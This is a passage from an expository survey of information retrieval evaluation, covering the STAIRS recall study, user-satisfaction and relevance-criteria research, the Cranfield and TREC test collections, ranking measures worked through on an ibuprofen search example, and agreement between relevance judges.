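or less than 3%. The calculation assumes that the words occur independently, which words on the same subject usually don't, and each search combined the results of several queries. The true loss was therefore smaller, but the calculation helps to explain why it was invisible. Every added word removed irrelevant documents, which the lawyers would have seen and complained about, along with relevant ones that they would never see. The results looked better and better as the search got worse.

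Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall, and they tested this. When a lawyer accepted the first batch of documents without revisions, precision averaged 85.4%, compared with 79% for all requests. The difference fits their suspicion but wasn't statistically significant. In 1960, Don Swanson had described the general mistake as the "fallacy of abundance", in which a reader whose library search turns up plenty of material assumes that little remains hidden.

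Soergel's measure might not have exposed the failure in this case. According to Blair, the city had settled out of court just before the test, partly because the defence had convinced it that they had better control of the documents. Judged by the outcome, the company's task had gone rather well, because its opponents also believed in STAIRS. Because the case was over, the lawyers also had less at stake when they made their 51 requests than they would have had in a live case, and they were reading hundreds of documents a day on top of their other work. They may have said they were satisfied a little sooner than they would have before a trial.

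### Salton's objections

Gerard Salton, whose own experiments had favoured automatic text searching, thought the STAIRS result was good. His *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) compared it with a 1960s evaluation of Medlars, the US National Library of Medicine's search service. Experts had indexed its 700,000 or so documents by hand. Searches averaged 58% recall and 50% precision. Narrow queries raised precision to about 80% but lowered recall to 19%, almost exactly the same as STAIRS. Broad queries could reach 89% recall, but the user then had to look through 500 or 600 documents, four-fifths of them irrelevant.

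Salton also complained that Blair and Maron had recommended manual indexing without testing it against STAIRS. He thought lawyers were unusual in needing nearly every relevant document. A researcher or student might be entirely happy with a fifth of them if three out of four documents retrieved were useful.

In 1996 Blair acknowledged that the STAIRS study hadn't compared the system with manual indexing, though he doubted that manual systems would have had much worse recall. He also answered the suspicion that this system or its users were unusually bad by pointing out that IBM had regularly brought potential customers to see the installation and had the same lawyers and paralegals demonstrate it. Daniel Dabney had since found similarly poor results in databases of case law. Blair thought 20% recall was close to the best that simple full-text searching could achieve on a collection of that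 size, since most searchers, unlike those in the study, wouldn't have chosen the documents themselves.

Salton was right that the study didn't show manual indexing to be better, but his comparison makes the finding about satisfaction more worrying. The lawyers thought they had found over 75% of the relevant documents when they had found about 20%. That gap is just as large if 20% is normal, which would suggest that satisfied users of other systems were missing just as much. His point about students is close to Soergel's view that the importance of recall depends on the task.

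### What users' ratings respond to

In *The relevance of recall and precision in user evaluation*, Su (1994) found that users' judgements of how successful a search was had no significant correlation with precision, but did correlate significantly with their satisfaction with the completeness of the results. The study compared 20 measures with the judgements of 40 people from a university, each of whom had a real problem to research and had one of six professional searchers search for them. If users cared only about the quality of what they saw, their satisfaction should have risen and fallen with precision.

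So these users did care about completeness, which is a point against Cooper's dismissal of recall. But Su correlated success with their impression of completeness, and did not directly test how complete the results were. The lawyers' impression of completeness was too high by a factor of nearly four. Comparing two opinions from the same person about the same search is also risky, because someone in a good mood may rate everything highly. Tagliacozzo (1977), in *Estimating the satisfaction of information users*, had already analysed follow-up data from users of a retrieval service and warned that several factors influence people's answers. She advised exploring different aspects of the outcome.

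A search engine could also tell users how much they are missing. In *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction*, Hoenkamp and van Vugt (2001) built a fake search engine that returned ten prepared results and, on some tasks, a pie chart of the share of all relevant documents it had supposedly found. The researchers made up this figure, setting it low (10 to 30%), medium (40 to 60%) or high (70 to 90%) regardless of the results. Each of the 32 participants did 24 tasks, some requiring one relevant document, some several and some all of them.

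Satisfaction depended overwhelmingly on whether the results met the need the researchers had set up. On an 11-point scale, participants rated the documents 9.2 on average when the results met that need and 4.2 when they didn't. The pie chart, which showed how much of the relevant material the system had found, had much less effect. When the task called for every relevant document and the results were good, participants gave a 9.0 if the chart showed a low share and a 9.9 if it showed a high one. That difference was statistically significant, but someone who needs every document has little reason to give a 9.0 after learning that the system found at most 30% of them. The chart also had some effect on ratings when the results were poor, but it didn't change whether people wanted to keep searching.

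This doesn't prove that recall is unimportant to users, because the participants had nothing to lose by missing a document. They also seem to have understood that ten results were unlikely to be everything. On tasks that called for every relevant document, 44.5% wanted to keep searching even after good results, compared with 7% on tasks that called for a single document. A percentage on a chart added little to that understanding, since it showed that documents were missing but not what was in them.

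### What a user is in a position to judge

A user's satisfaction is good evidence about things they can check by looking at the result. Someone who wanted the NHS page on ibuprofen knows when it's on the screen, and someone who wanted a stroganoff recipe can tell whether the one they found suits the ingredients they have. Users are also the best judges of whether a page is too difficult for them or repeats what they already know. Cooper's preference for the user's valuation over an outsider's seems right on these matters, and the lawyers' consistency supports it.

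Satisfaction is weak evidence when the value of a search depends on something outside the results. The lawyers couldn't verify their claim to have 75% of the documents, because they had no way to inspect the other 40,000. A search that finds nothing has the same problem, because the memo the user wanted may exist but use other words. Satisfaction is also weak evidence when the user can't tell whether the content is true, as with the page that calls ibuprofen harmless.

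Our searcher could make the lawyers' mistake with a single page. They read the list of side effects, see nothing about blood pressure tablets and feel reassured. If a tester asked them then, they would say the search had gone well, partly because the warning was missing.

Complaints are usually easier to trust than praise. A user who says "this isn't what I wanted" is comparing a result with a need they know something about, while one who says "I have everything I need" may be guessing about pages they haven't seen. A tester can reduce the guesswork as Blair and Maron did, by finding some of those pages (one would be enough for our searcher) and asking the same user to judge them.

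## Interviews and observation of how people choose documents

When users report only that they are satisfied, the tester doesn't learn why. In the early 1990s, several researchers began asking people for their reasons, one document at a time, as Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan had proposed in their 1990 review. The researchers wanted to know people's criteria, such as whether a document is recent, and the clues people use to apply them, such as a publication date.

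### Marking documents and explaining the marks

In *User-defined relevance criteria*, Barry (1994) gave 18 people at a university documents from a search for information they actually needed. The participants circled anything that would make them pursue a document and crossed out anything that would put them off. Barry then asked them about every mark, taped the conversations and sorted their reasons into categories.

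If our searcher had taken part, they might have circled "high blood pressure" in the NHS warning and explained that they take tablets for it. They might also have crossed out the title of a specialist paper on the kidney because they couldn't follow it.

Barry identified 23 categories of reasons people gave for choosing documents. Some concerned the document, such as whether it pointed to other sources. Others concerned the reader, such as whether they agreed with what it said or how much time they had. The reasons concerning the reader fit Patrick Wilson's idea of situational relevance, since a reader with a different deadline would mark the same page differently.

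Schamber (1991), in *Users' criteria for evaluation in multimedia information seeking and use situations*, interviewed 30 people who needed weather information to make decisions at work. They described situations where they had needed it and evaluated the sources they had used, which ranged from spoken reports to maps. The dissertation lists 32 categories of criteria, but Saracevic (2007) gives 22 for Schamber's 1991 conference paper. T. K. Park also arrived at 22 in 1993, after interviewing four faculty members and six graduate students about the results of searches done for them. The match means little, because researchers can merge or split categories as they like.

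The users of weather information talked most about how well a source presented its information, then about how current and reliable it was. Accuracy ranked ninth in mentions out of ten groups of criteria. These users surely cared whether a forecast was right, but people may mainly mention what differs between their sources. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of importance.

In 1998 Barry and Schamber compared their two studies and found ten criteria in common, even though one group was choosing documents for academic work and the other was using weather reports. Arthur Taylor (2009), in *Relevance Criterion Choices in Relation to Search Progress*, gives short descriptions of them, and our searcher might put them as questions like these:

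| Criterion | What our searcher might ask |
|---|---|
| Depth, scope or specificity | Does it cover my type of tablet? |
| Accuracy or validity | Is it right about the risk? |
| Clarity | Is it clearly written? |
| Currency | Is the advice up to date? |
| Tangibility | Does it deal with real cases, or only theory? |
| Quality of source | Does it come from someone reputable? |
| Accessibility | Will it take money or effort to get at? |
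| Availability of information | Can I find this information anywhere? |
| Verification | Does it agree with the other pages I've read? |
| Affectiveness | Does it reassure me or frighten me? |

Topic isn't in the table because Barry and Schamber took it for granted.

In 1997 Raya Fidel and Michael Crandall observed 34 sessions in which 15 users of engineering information thought aloud as they kept or deleted technical reports. The researchers recorded 13 criteria for keeping a report and 14 for rejecting one. People who explain a decision while they make it have less time to revise their reasons. These participants also differed from most in studies of this kind because they were not choosing sources for a university project.

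### How far topic decides

To find out how much topic matters, Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald counted it along with the other criteria people use in *User Perspectives on Relevance Criteria* (2002). They studied 12 graduate students, nearly all of whom were writing a dissertation or thesis. Maglaughlin searched several databases for each student and gave them the 20 most recent results, mostly as abstracts. The students marked passages in favor of and against each document, then rated the whole document relevant, partially relevant or not relevant.

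The researchers identified 29 criteria. Subject matter accounted for 52.8% of the mentions when students explained their marks on passages, and 40.3% when they explained their ratings of whole documents. Depth or scope came next for whole documents, at 14.3%. Some other reasons were personal. One student was nervous that an article might have already done the research they were doing, and another complained that Picasso was "way over done".

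Students often saw reasons both for and against the same document. They raised at least one objection to 61 of the 111 documents they rated relevant, and found something in favour of 17 of the 38 they rated not relevant. A tester who recorded only the final ratings would have missed these mixed opinions.

Saracevic reviewed 16 studies of the criteria people use to choose documents, with participants including schoolchildren, engineers and humanities scholars. He concluded that different people use much the same few criteria. Some concern the document: its content, its form and cost, and whether the reader can trust it. Others concern its fit with the person, such as their task, what they already know and can understand, their feelings and their beliefs. People combine several criteria at once and give them different weights. Children, for instance, care little about a source's authority,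 while university faculty care a lot. Content, including topic, usually matters most, but other criteria also affect the decision.

Saracevic asked readers to treat these conclusions as hypotheses, because each team had used its own methods and labels. Most of the researchers had only described or counted reasons, but in 2006 Yunjie Xu and Zhiwei Chen tested which criteria were associated with higher relevance. They had 132 students, nearly all undergraduates, search the web and evaluate two pages each. Topicality and novelty were most strongly associated with relevance. Reliability and understandability had a weaker association, and scope had no significant association.

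The result for scope is odd, because depth or scope appeared in ten of the eleven studies that Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald compared. People may mention depth because they can easily see it in an abstract, even if it seldom changes their judgment. But Xu and Chen's students chose which two pages to evaluate, so they may already have skipped the shallow ones.

People also weigh criteria differently depending on why they are searching. In a follow-up study by Xu, 113 undergraduates searched for self-education or relaxation. Topic still mattered for both purposes. Novelty and reliability made a page more informative to them, but novelty did not increase their enjoyment, which depended on whether they could understand the page.

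The usual method probably makes a match on topic look more necessary than it is. Most participants saw only documents that a search on their topic had found, so they had no chance to accept a useful document on another subject. In a study like Barry's, our searcher would have marked up pages about ibuprofen, and the page on paracetamol, which might have solved the problem, would probably not have been among them.

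### The same person later in the task

Most of these interviews covered one moment, but people's needs change as they work. Alan Rees and Douglas Schultz tested this in 1967 by taking 184 judges through three stages of a simulated medical research project. Arthur Taylor reports that the judges rated fewer documents relevant in the later stages.

Steve Smithson's 1994 study followed 22 graduate students who had a semester to write a report on management information systems. Intermediaries searched for documents on their behalf, and the students judged the relevance of 1,406 documents in total, at the start and again at the end. Of the documents they judged relevant at the start, they still considered 82% relevant at the end but cited only 12%. At least 70% therefore stayed relevant without being cited. These figures varied a lot from student to student.

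The 82% leaves out some changes of mind. Smithson's students scored usefulness on a six-point scale, which he then split into two groups near the middle, so a document could drop from "very useful" to "useful" without counting as a change. The 12% is a low estimate of how many documents helped, because a writer can learn from a source without citing it. Even so, the gap between the two figures is a reason for caution about treating a relevance judgment as a measure of utility.

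*Changes in relevance criteria and problem stages in task performance* (Vakkari and Hakala, 2000) reports on eleven students in a term-long course on preparing a research proposal for a master's thesis. The students searched for references at the beginning, middle and end of the course, and judged 23%, 11% and 13% of them relevant, respectively. Saracevic takes such findings as a sign that people judge more strictly as their task becomes clearer. But these students ran a new search each time, whereas Smithson's students went back over documents they had already judged. The share judged relevant may therefore have fallen partly because the searches returned different references, or because the students had already found the best ones.

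The share of relevant references halved, but the mix of criteria barely changed. Judy Bateman also found little change in 1998, when 35 graduate students rated the importance of 40 criteria at six stages of writing a research paper. Arthur Taylor objects that Bateman asked only about the sources the students valued most, which left out the borderline documents where criteria might shift more.

Taylor ran three studies of his own, with 39, 82 and 53 undergraduates. In the two larger ones, students used a modified search engine for a project lasting four to five weeks and recorded their judgment of each page, the criteria behind it and their stage in the search. In all three studies, the criteria students chose varied with the stage by more than chance would explain. In an earlier study by Taylor and three colleagues, recency and specificity counted for more early in the search, while interest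 and unfamiliar sources counted for more later.

These findings can be reconciled, because a shift can be statistically significant and still be small. Saracevic concluded from eight studies that people keep roughly the same criteria throughout a task but may change how much each one matters. If so, designers of a search system could ask about the same criteria for the whole project, but they couldn't assume that a page the student rejected in the first week would still be unwanted in the tenth.

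### Reasons given and reasons acted on

All of this depends on people's ability to say why they chose a document. *How students evaluate sources and information when searching the World Wide Web*, a Dutch study, gives some reason to doubt that ability. The students could name more criteria than they had used to solve the assigned problems, and they admitted that they didn't always apply them when searching. Someone who was taught at school to check the author may give that as a reason, even if they chose the page because it was short.

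The reasons people give also depend on how researchers ask. In Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald's study, students explained their overall ratings of 129 of the 236 documents with criteria they hadn't mentioned when explaining their marks on passages. They may have thought of new reasons when they considered the whole document, or they may have been justifying a rating they had already made. The interviews can't show which, so an experimenter would have to change one feature of a document, such as its date, and see whether people's choices changed.

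Other criteria rarely or never come up because of how researchers set up a study. Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald had promised the students photocopies of any article they wanted, so nobody mentioned availability. Recency made up only about 1% of mentions, but it had already been used to select the articles before the interviews began. Nine of the 12 students had asked for current material, and Maglaughlin had given everyone the newest results.

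The samples are also small and mostly academic. "In a way, what was studied is student relevance," Saracevic wrote of the research as a whole. A graduate student with months to survey a field will want background reading and rival theories, which matter little to someone deciding about a painkiller at bedtime. Schamber's weather users, however, had practical decisions to make. Their criteria overlapped with those of Barry's academics, which is the best evidence here that the list also applies outside universities.

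### Answers written by a language model

The people in these studies were choosing among existing documents, so the findings don't establish how people judge an answer a language model wrote for them. Most of the criteria should still apply, because readers can judge any text by whether it is accurate, clear, detailed enough and new to them. Researchers could also use Barry's method almost unchanged, by having people mark up answers to their own questions and explain the marks.

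The clues are less likely to carry over to generated answers. The students in Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald's study relied on authors' names, the standing of journals and the type of document, and about 10% of their reasons for marking passages concerned the author. A generated answer has no author in that sense. If it cites sources, readers can apply those criteria to the sources, but may have to open them first. If it cites none, readers have to judge reliability from the text itself, and a confident, well-written mistake may look the same as good advice.

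The weight readers give each criterion may also change. If most generated answers are clear and on the subject, those qualities won't help a reader decide which to accept, however much they matter. The decision also differs, because the students in Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald's study could reject one abstract and turn to the next of 20, while someone who gets a single answer has nothing to compare it with.

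## Test collections and the measures computed from them

Interviews can explain why a student kept one article and rejected another, but they are too slow for an engineer who changed a search program this morning and wants to know whether the change helped. Engineers instead use a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of written requests, and a record of which documents a judge marked relevant to each request. The engineer runs every request through the old and new versions of the program and compares their scores, without recruiting any searchers.

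### The Cranfield experiments

The method came out of an argument among librarians about how to index the flood of technical reports that followed the Second World War. Some used elaborate classification schemes. Mortimer Taube, a government librarian, had found that the 40,000 subject headings in one large catalogue were combinations of only about 7,000 words, and he proposed indexing by the single words instead. Cleverdon (1991) recalled in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that neither side had firm data. In the late 1950s, Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, won a US grant of $28,000 to compare four indexing systems.

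An earlier comparison had failed because the two groups involved couldn't agree on which documents were relevant. Each group had indexed some 15,000 documents and searched them for the same requests, and then they met to compare results. At the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first request meant. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, notes that one group had taken a more liberal view of relevance than the other.

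The first Cranfield test therefore avoided relevance judgements. Cleverdon's team indexed 18,000 papers and collected 1,200 questions, each written from one of the papers, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. All four systems succeeded between 74% and 82% of the time. Most of the failures came from human error, and only about one in 20 involved the indexing system. According to *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008), the system that came last moved to first place when the team changed the layout of its card index. Critics objected that people don't normally write questions from a document they already have. The test also ignored precision, since a search could succeed while returning any number of irrelevant papers.

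For the second test, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wrote to about 200 authors of recent research papers. He asked each to state the problem behind the paper as a question, to add other questions that had come up during the work, and to grade the references they had cited from 1 to 5 for relevance to each question. Those references became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions, and sent anything promising to the author for a final decision. Each question had only one judge, the person who had needed the answer, so nobody tried to reach agreement among judges.

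The team used the collection to compare 29 ways of describing documents. Single words taken directly from the text did better than nearly all the others, and only merging synonyms or different forms of a word improved on them. Cleverdon wrote that nobody had thought this remotely possible. The team also measured how much recall was lost as precision rose. When a document had to share only one word with the question, recall was 95% and precision 0.9%. When it had to share three, precision rose to 4.1% and recall fell to 69.5%. The lawyers using STAIRS also gave up recall for precision every time they added a word to a query.

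### TREC and pooling

By 1990 the operators of commercial search systems doubted that techniques developed on such small collections would work on their much larger ones, and some researchers wondered whether test collections were still useful. Robertson and a colleague wrote a paper in 1991 arguing that the field was moving away from test collections and towards studies of users, a prediction Robertson later called "a bad call". Before the paper appeared, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which has built large test collections every year since 1992.

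NIST couldn't have judges read everything, as Cleverdon's students had. A standard TREC collection has 800,000 to a million documents and 50 requests, which TREC calls topics. So it used pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, describes the yearly cycle:

1. NIST sends the documents and topics to research groups around the world.
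2. Each group runs the topics through its own system and returns a ranked list of documents for each one.
3. For each topic, NIST combines the top 100 documents from every list into a pool and removes duplicates.
4. A judge reads the pool and marks each document relevant or not. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.
5. NIST scores all the lists, and the groups meet to discuss the results.

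Blair and Maron had looked for missing documents near the lawyers' own queries. Pooling instead relies on many systems that miss different documents. In 1999, for the eighth TREC, NIST pooled 71 lists per topic from a collection of about 525,000 documents. Judges assessed 86,830 pairs of topic and document, roughly one in 300 of those possible.

The original judges certainly missed some relevant documents, and a new kind of system might be good at finding exactly those. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, checked this by running five systems from 2021 on the 1999 collection. Three of the systems used neural networks of the type behind today's language models. Voorhees gives the results in an award lecture, *What Gets Measured Gets Done*. Judges read 3,842 more documents and found 158 relevant ones that the original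 judges had never seen. The team then ranked all the systems with the old judgements and again with the enlarged set. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 when one reverses the other. Here it was 0.9933, so the old judgements still ranked the new systems fairly.

Pooling needs varied systems, deep pools and a collection that isn't too big. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) discusses a 2021 collection that failed. It was 3.7 times as large as its predecessor, and the judges began with only the top 10 results from each system before a program suggested more. For 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of the documents they judged were relevant, so there were probably many more relevant documents that nobody had read. Many systems also filled their first ten places with relevant documents, so a measure based on those places barely distinguished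 the systems.

### What the judgements leave out

This kind of testing depends on five assumptions about relevance, which Saracevic calls postulates, and on a sixth when judges read only some of the documents in a collection. Each leaves out part of our ibuprofen searcher's situation that evening.

| Postulate | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Topical: only a match with the subject of the request counts | The blood pressure tablets and the decision about tonight's dose |
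| Binary: a document is relevant or it isn't | The difference between a page that settles the question and one that touches on it |
| Independent: each document can be judged without the others | The fact that a second copy of the warning adds almost nothing |
| Stable: judgements don't change over time | The New Zealand page, which was no use until the searcher fetched the packet |
| Consistent: judges agree, or their differences don't affect how systems rank | The different needs of the searcher and the nursing student |
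| Complete: the judged documents include all the relevant ones | Any helpful page that no system in the pool retrieved |

Some of these are easier to give up than others. The Cranfield tests already used five grades of relevance, and testers can keep such grades instead of reducing them to yes or no. Robertson points out that the method doesn't strictly require topical judgements either, because whatever criteria the judges apply define the task. NIST could write a topic about a person who takes ramipril, is in pain and must decide tonight, and a judge could mark documents with that person in mind.

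In practice, TREC topics include little about the people searching. One topic from 2004 is about which recycling projects have been successful. Under its judging instructions, guidelines alone are not relevant, but the name of a state identified as a successful recycler is. Nothing in the instructions identifies who wants the answer or how they will use it.

The assumption that each document's relevance is independent of the others is harder to give up, because a judge's marks must hold whatever order the documents come in. A judge who marked the second copy of a warning as worthless would have to swap the two marks for a system that returned the copies in the opposite order. The assumption that a user's judgments are stable causes a similar difficulty. Robertson (1993), in *Retrieval and relevance*, observed that testers treat a user's change of mind as a problem, although it may mean that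 the search has taught the user something.

### The user inside each measure

Even with the judgements settled, testers still have to turn them into a score, and every way of doing so assumes a particular kind of user. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (2015), make this point about measures in general, and it is easy to see in a small example. Suppose a search for "ibuprofen side effects" returns five pages, and a judge grades them from 0 to 3 by topic:

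1. The NHS list of side effects: 3
2. A shop that sells ibuprofen: 0
3. An encyclopedia article with a section on side effects: 2
4. A history of painkillers: 0
5. The NHS warning about other medicines: 1

Assume that the three pages with a grade above 0 are all the relevant documents in the collection.

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Here precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure fits a user who reads all five pages and doesn't care about their order, because moving the best page from first place to fifth wouldn't change the score.

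Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Here the first result is relevant, so the score is 1. This measure suits a user who wants one relevant page and stops on reaching it.

Average precision, long a standard measure at TREC, takes the precision at the position of each relevant document and averages them:

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.76

This fits a user who is equally likely to want one, two or all three of the relevant pages and who stops after finding that many.

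Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, uses the grades as well as the positions. In a common version, the tester divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one, and adds up the results:

DCG = 3/log₂2 + 0 + 2/log₂4 + 0 + 1/log₂6 = 3 + 1 + 0.387 = 4.387

The tester then does the same for the best possible order, with grades of 3, 2 and 1 in the first three places:

ideal DCG = 3/log₂2 + 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 3 + 1.262 + 0.5 = 4.762

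nDCG = 4.387 ÷ 4.762 ≈ 0.92

The logarithm represents a user who gets less from a document the further down it appears. A document in fifth place counts for about 39% of what it would in first. Dividing by the ideal ranking's score makes 1 the highest possible score for every request, however many relevant documents the collection holds.

Rank-biased precision describes its user more openly. After each result, the user goes on to the next with a fixed probability p:

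RBP = (1 − p) × the sum of p^(position − 1) over the relevant results

If p is 0.85, the user looks at 6.7 results on average and the list scores 0.34. An impatient user with a p of 0.5 looks at two results on average. The same list then scores 0.66 because its best page comes first.

Our searcher needs only the fifth page. The next table shows the scores for the same five results, first with the topical grades and then with only the fifth page counted as relevant.

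| Measure | Topical grades | Only the fifth page relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| nDCG | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

A tester who reports 0.92 for this search has assumed a user like the nursing student. Choosing a different measure can't correct that assumption, since all five are computed from the judge's marks. The five differ only in the assumptions behind them about how far down the page the user will go and how much the user wants to find.

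### Requests with several possible intents

The student and our searcher typed the same words, so a sensible system might try to serve both. A TREC task on diverse results tested whether systems did this. Each topic had several subtopics, which stood for different needs behind the same query (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010, *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*). Judges marked every document separately against each subtopic.

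Intent-aware precision computes precision for each intent and then takes an average, weighted by how common the intents are. Suppose 80% of people who type "ibuprofen side effects" want the general list and 20% want to know about other medicines. Five different pages about general side effects have a precision of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

If the system replaces one of those pages with the warning, precision is 4/5 for the first group and 1/5 for the second:

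0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

So the score falls when the system starts to help the minority, because intent-aware precision still counts every relevant page as worth the same. Yet nearly everyone would think the second list better, since a student with four pages about side effects hardly misses the fifth, while our searcher gains the only page that matters to them.

Alpha-nDCG deals with this by giving less credit for repetition. A page scores a point for each intent it serves, but the tester multiplies that point by (1 − α) for every earlier page that served the same intent. Repeated pages get full credit when α is 0, and only the first page for each intent gets credit when α is 1. With α at 0.5, five pages about general side effects score 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If the warning were in fifth place instead, it would score 1. The tester then applies the same discount for position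 as in ordinary nDCG and divides by the best possible total.

| Results | Intent-aware precision | Alpha-nDCG (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Five general pages | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Four general pages, then the warning | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| One general page, the warning, then three general pages | 0.68 | 1.00 |

In this form, alpha-nDCG gives both intents equal weight, however rare one of them is. Intent-aware precision weights each intent by its popularity, but the tester has to supply those weights. In the TREC data, the testers assumed that all of a query's subtopics were equally popular.

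An intent-aware score is also an average over different people, so it doesn't describe any one person's experience. In a pilot, Sanderson and colleagues asked people which of two result lists was better for an ambiguous query as a whole, but they couldn't judge this reliably. The researchers had to give each person one subtopic and combine the answers afterwards. That seems right, since nobody has four-fifths of one need and a fifth of another. The score covers only the intents somebody listed. If the person who wrote the subtopics didn't think of blood pressure tablets, a system would get no credit for the warning.

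### One need in forty-four wordings

Intent-aware measures handle a single query that can express several needs. People also commonly word the same need in different ways, as the stroganoff recipe searches showed, but an ordinary test collection gives each system only one wording per need.

Bailey and colleagues measured how much people's queries vary for the same need. They took 180 TREC topics and rewrote each as a short story addressed to the reader. The recycling topic became a story about a city that had just adopted a zero-waste policy. People recruited online read the stories and gave the first query they would type. After the researchers removed careless participants and corrected the spelling, 7,969 queries from 98 people remained, about 44 for each need, and 5,046 of the queries were different. For recycling, 11 people typed "successful recycling projects", but nearly half of the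 queries came from only one person each.

The researchers then ran the queries through two ranking methods and analysed the scores for 110 of the needs, together with those of the systems that had originally taken part in TREC. They estimated how much of the variation each factor accounted for once they had allowed for the other two. For average precision, the wording of the query accounted for 55%, the choice of system for 20% and the topic for 14%. Results for nDCG were similar, at 59%, 28% and 16%. (These shares needn't add up to 100%, because each leaves out the variation that the other factors explain.)

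The wording of a query could also change which system did better. One of the two ranking methods was better on average, but for most topics the other did better on some queries. A test with a single wording per topic might therefore favor the system that suits the topic writer's wording.

The exact percentages are unreliable, partly because many of the new queries retrieved documents that no TREC judge had read, and the researchers had to count those as not relevant. An unusual query may have scored badly because it found relevant documents that nobody had judged. The stories also left out some details of the original topics. One about hormone treatment in Britain omitted the word "postmenopausal", which was in TREC's description. The general result is more reliable, because a 1999 TREC exercise with 23 sets of queries had also found that wording usually mattered more than the system.

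People differed just as much in how many pages they expected to need. One participant expected to open a page for only five of 65 tasks, while another expected to need 11 or more useful pages every time. Cooper had complained in 1968 that most measures ignored how much material the user wanted. Bailey and colleagues built that amount into several measures, so the imagined user stops sooner on tasks that require less material.

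### Harter's attack and the reply

Stephen Harter, who had rejected topical relevance in 1992, criticised the tests themselves in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (1996). He argued that researchers had long known how widely relevance judgements vary, yet had left the effects on measured performance "almost completely unstudied". According to Saracevic, who describes the article as scathing, Harter also objected that the tests ignore the many features of a person's situation and thinking that affect what they find relevant and cause real disagreements between people and between groups.

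*The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (Cleverdon, 1970) recalculated the Cranfield results for 19 index languages with three new sets of relevance judgements. The new rankings all correlated with the original at 0.921 or higher. But the test used one small collection in one field, and most of the larger experiments on how far judges disagree came later.

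The usual defence is that the method worked. Saracevic accepted that the postulates give a very simplified view of relevance, but said that decades of tests built on them had produced search systems that were "much, much better". There is good evidence of improvement within the tests. The team behind SMART, Salton's search system, kept a copy of the version it entered in each of the first eight TRECs, then ran every copy on all eight collections. Voorhees reports that the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. Robertson's own group developed the ranking formula BM25 at TREC, and several commercial search systems later adopted it.

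This is strong evidence that the tests had value. Matching a request to documents on its subject was a hard problem in 1992, and a searcher who gets nothing on the subject usually gets nothing useful. Voorhees calls success at the laboratory task "necessary (though not sufficient)" for helping people find information.

It is a weaker reply to Harter. The SMART scores doubled on test collections, so the doubling can't show that the collections measure the right thing. Saracevic also gave better technology some of the credit for better search. Harter's complaint was about everything that topical matching leaves out, and better topical matching doesn't answer it. Our searcher would have had a better list of side effects in 1999 than in 1992, but the search still wouldn't have turned up a warning.

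### What a better score establishes

A test collection can show that one system ranks documents better than another for the collection's requests, according to its judges, and for the kind of user the measure models. The comparison takes little effort, and anyone with the same collection can repeat it years later.

The scores mean much less by themselves. An average precision of 0.3 may be excellent on hard topics and poor on easy ones, so comparing TREC's winning scores from year to year doesn't measure progress. The SMART team therefore had to keep old versions of its system. Small differences between systems' scores are unreliable too. Voorhees examined how often a different set of topics would reverse the order of two systems, and concluded that researchers often report differences too small to support a confident claim.

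Engineers also want to know whether the better system will help people in use. The textbook chapter *Evaluation* says the field generally assumes that a method that does well under many experimental conditions will probably do well in operation. Only experiments with searchers can test that assumption, because a test collection has no users. Robertson adds that finding documents is at best one step in what a person is trying to do, and that researchers understand little about how that step relates to the rest of the task.

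A test collection also can't show what happens before a request exists. The 1960s evaluation of Medlars could, because it used medical researchers who had real needs and judged the results themselves. Some wrote to the service, while others discussed their needs face to face with an expert searcher. Robertson reports that the interviews led to somewhat worse searches. The evaluators attributed this to the fact that people who wrote a letter had to work out what they wanted and put it in their own words, while in an interview the expert tended to jump to the system's index terms before understanding the need. Medlars changed how it trained its searchers as a result.

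## Experiments on how far judges agree, human and machine

Every score from a test collection depends on which documents a judge marked as relevant, so testers need to know how much the scores would change with a different judge. They first learned by accident how badly judges can disagree, in the early comparison of indexing systems. *Seven years of work on the organization of materials* (Gull, 1956) reported the test. One group worked for a US military agency that indexed by subject headings, and the other for Documentation Inc., Mortimer Taube's company, which indexed by single words. Both groups searched for the same 98 requests, judged the results separately, and ended up arguing over what a request meant.

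Each group then reviewed the documents the other had judged relevant and accepted some more of them. Saracevic reports that their final rate of agreement was still only 30.9%, and the evaluation collapsed. Both groups had a system to defend, which gave them more reason to disagree than most judges have, but later experiments with neutral judges produced similar figures. Saracevic says testers learned never to use more than one judge per request. This gives them a set of marks without conflicts, but they can't tell how many another judge would have changed.

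### How much judges overlap

The usual measure of agreement is overlap:

overlap = documents both judges call relevant ÷ documents at least one judge calls relevant

Suppose a nurse and a librarian each go through the 1,000 health leaflets and mark those relevant to the query "ibuprofen side effects". The nurse marks 20 and the librarian marks 16, including nine that the nurse also marked. Together they mark 27 different leaflets, so the overlap is 9/27, or 33%.

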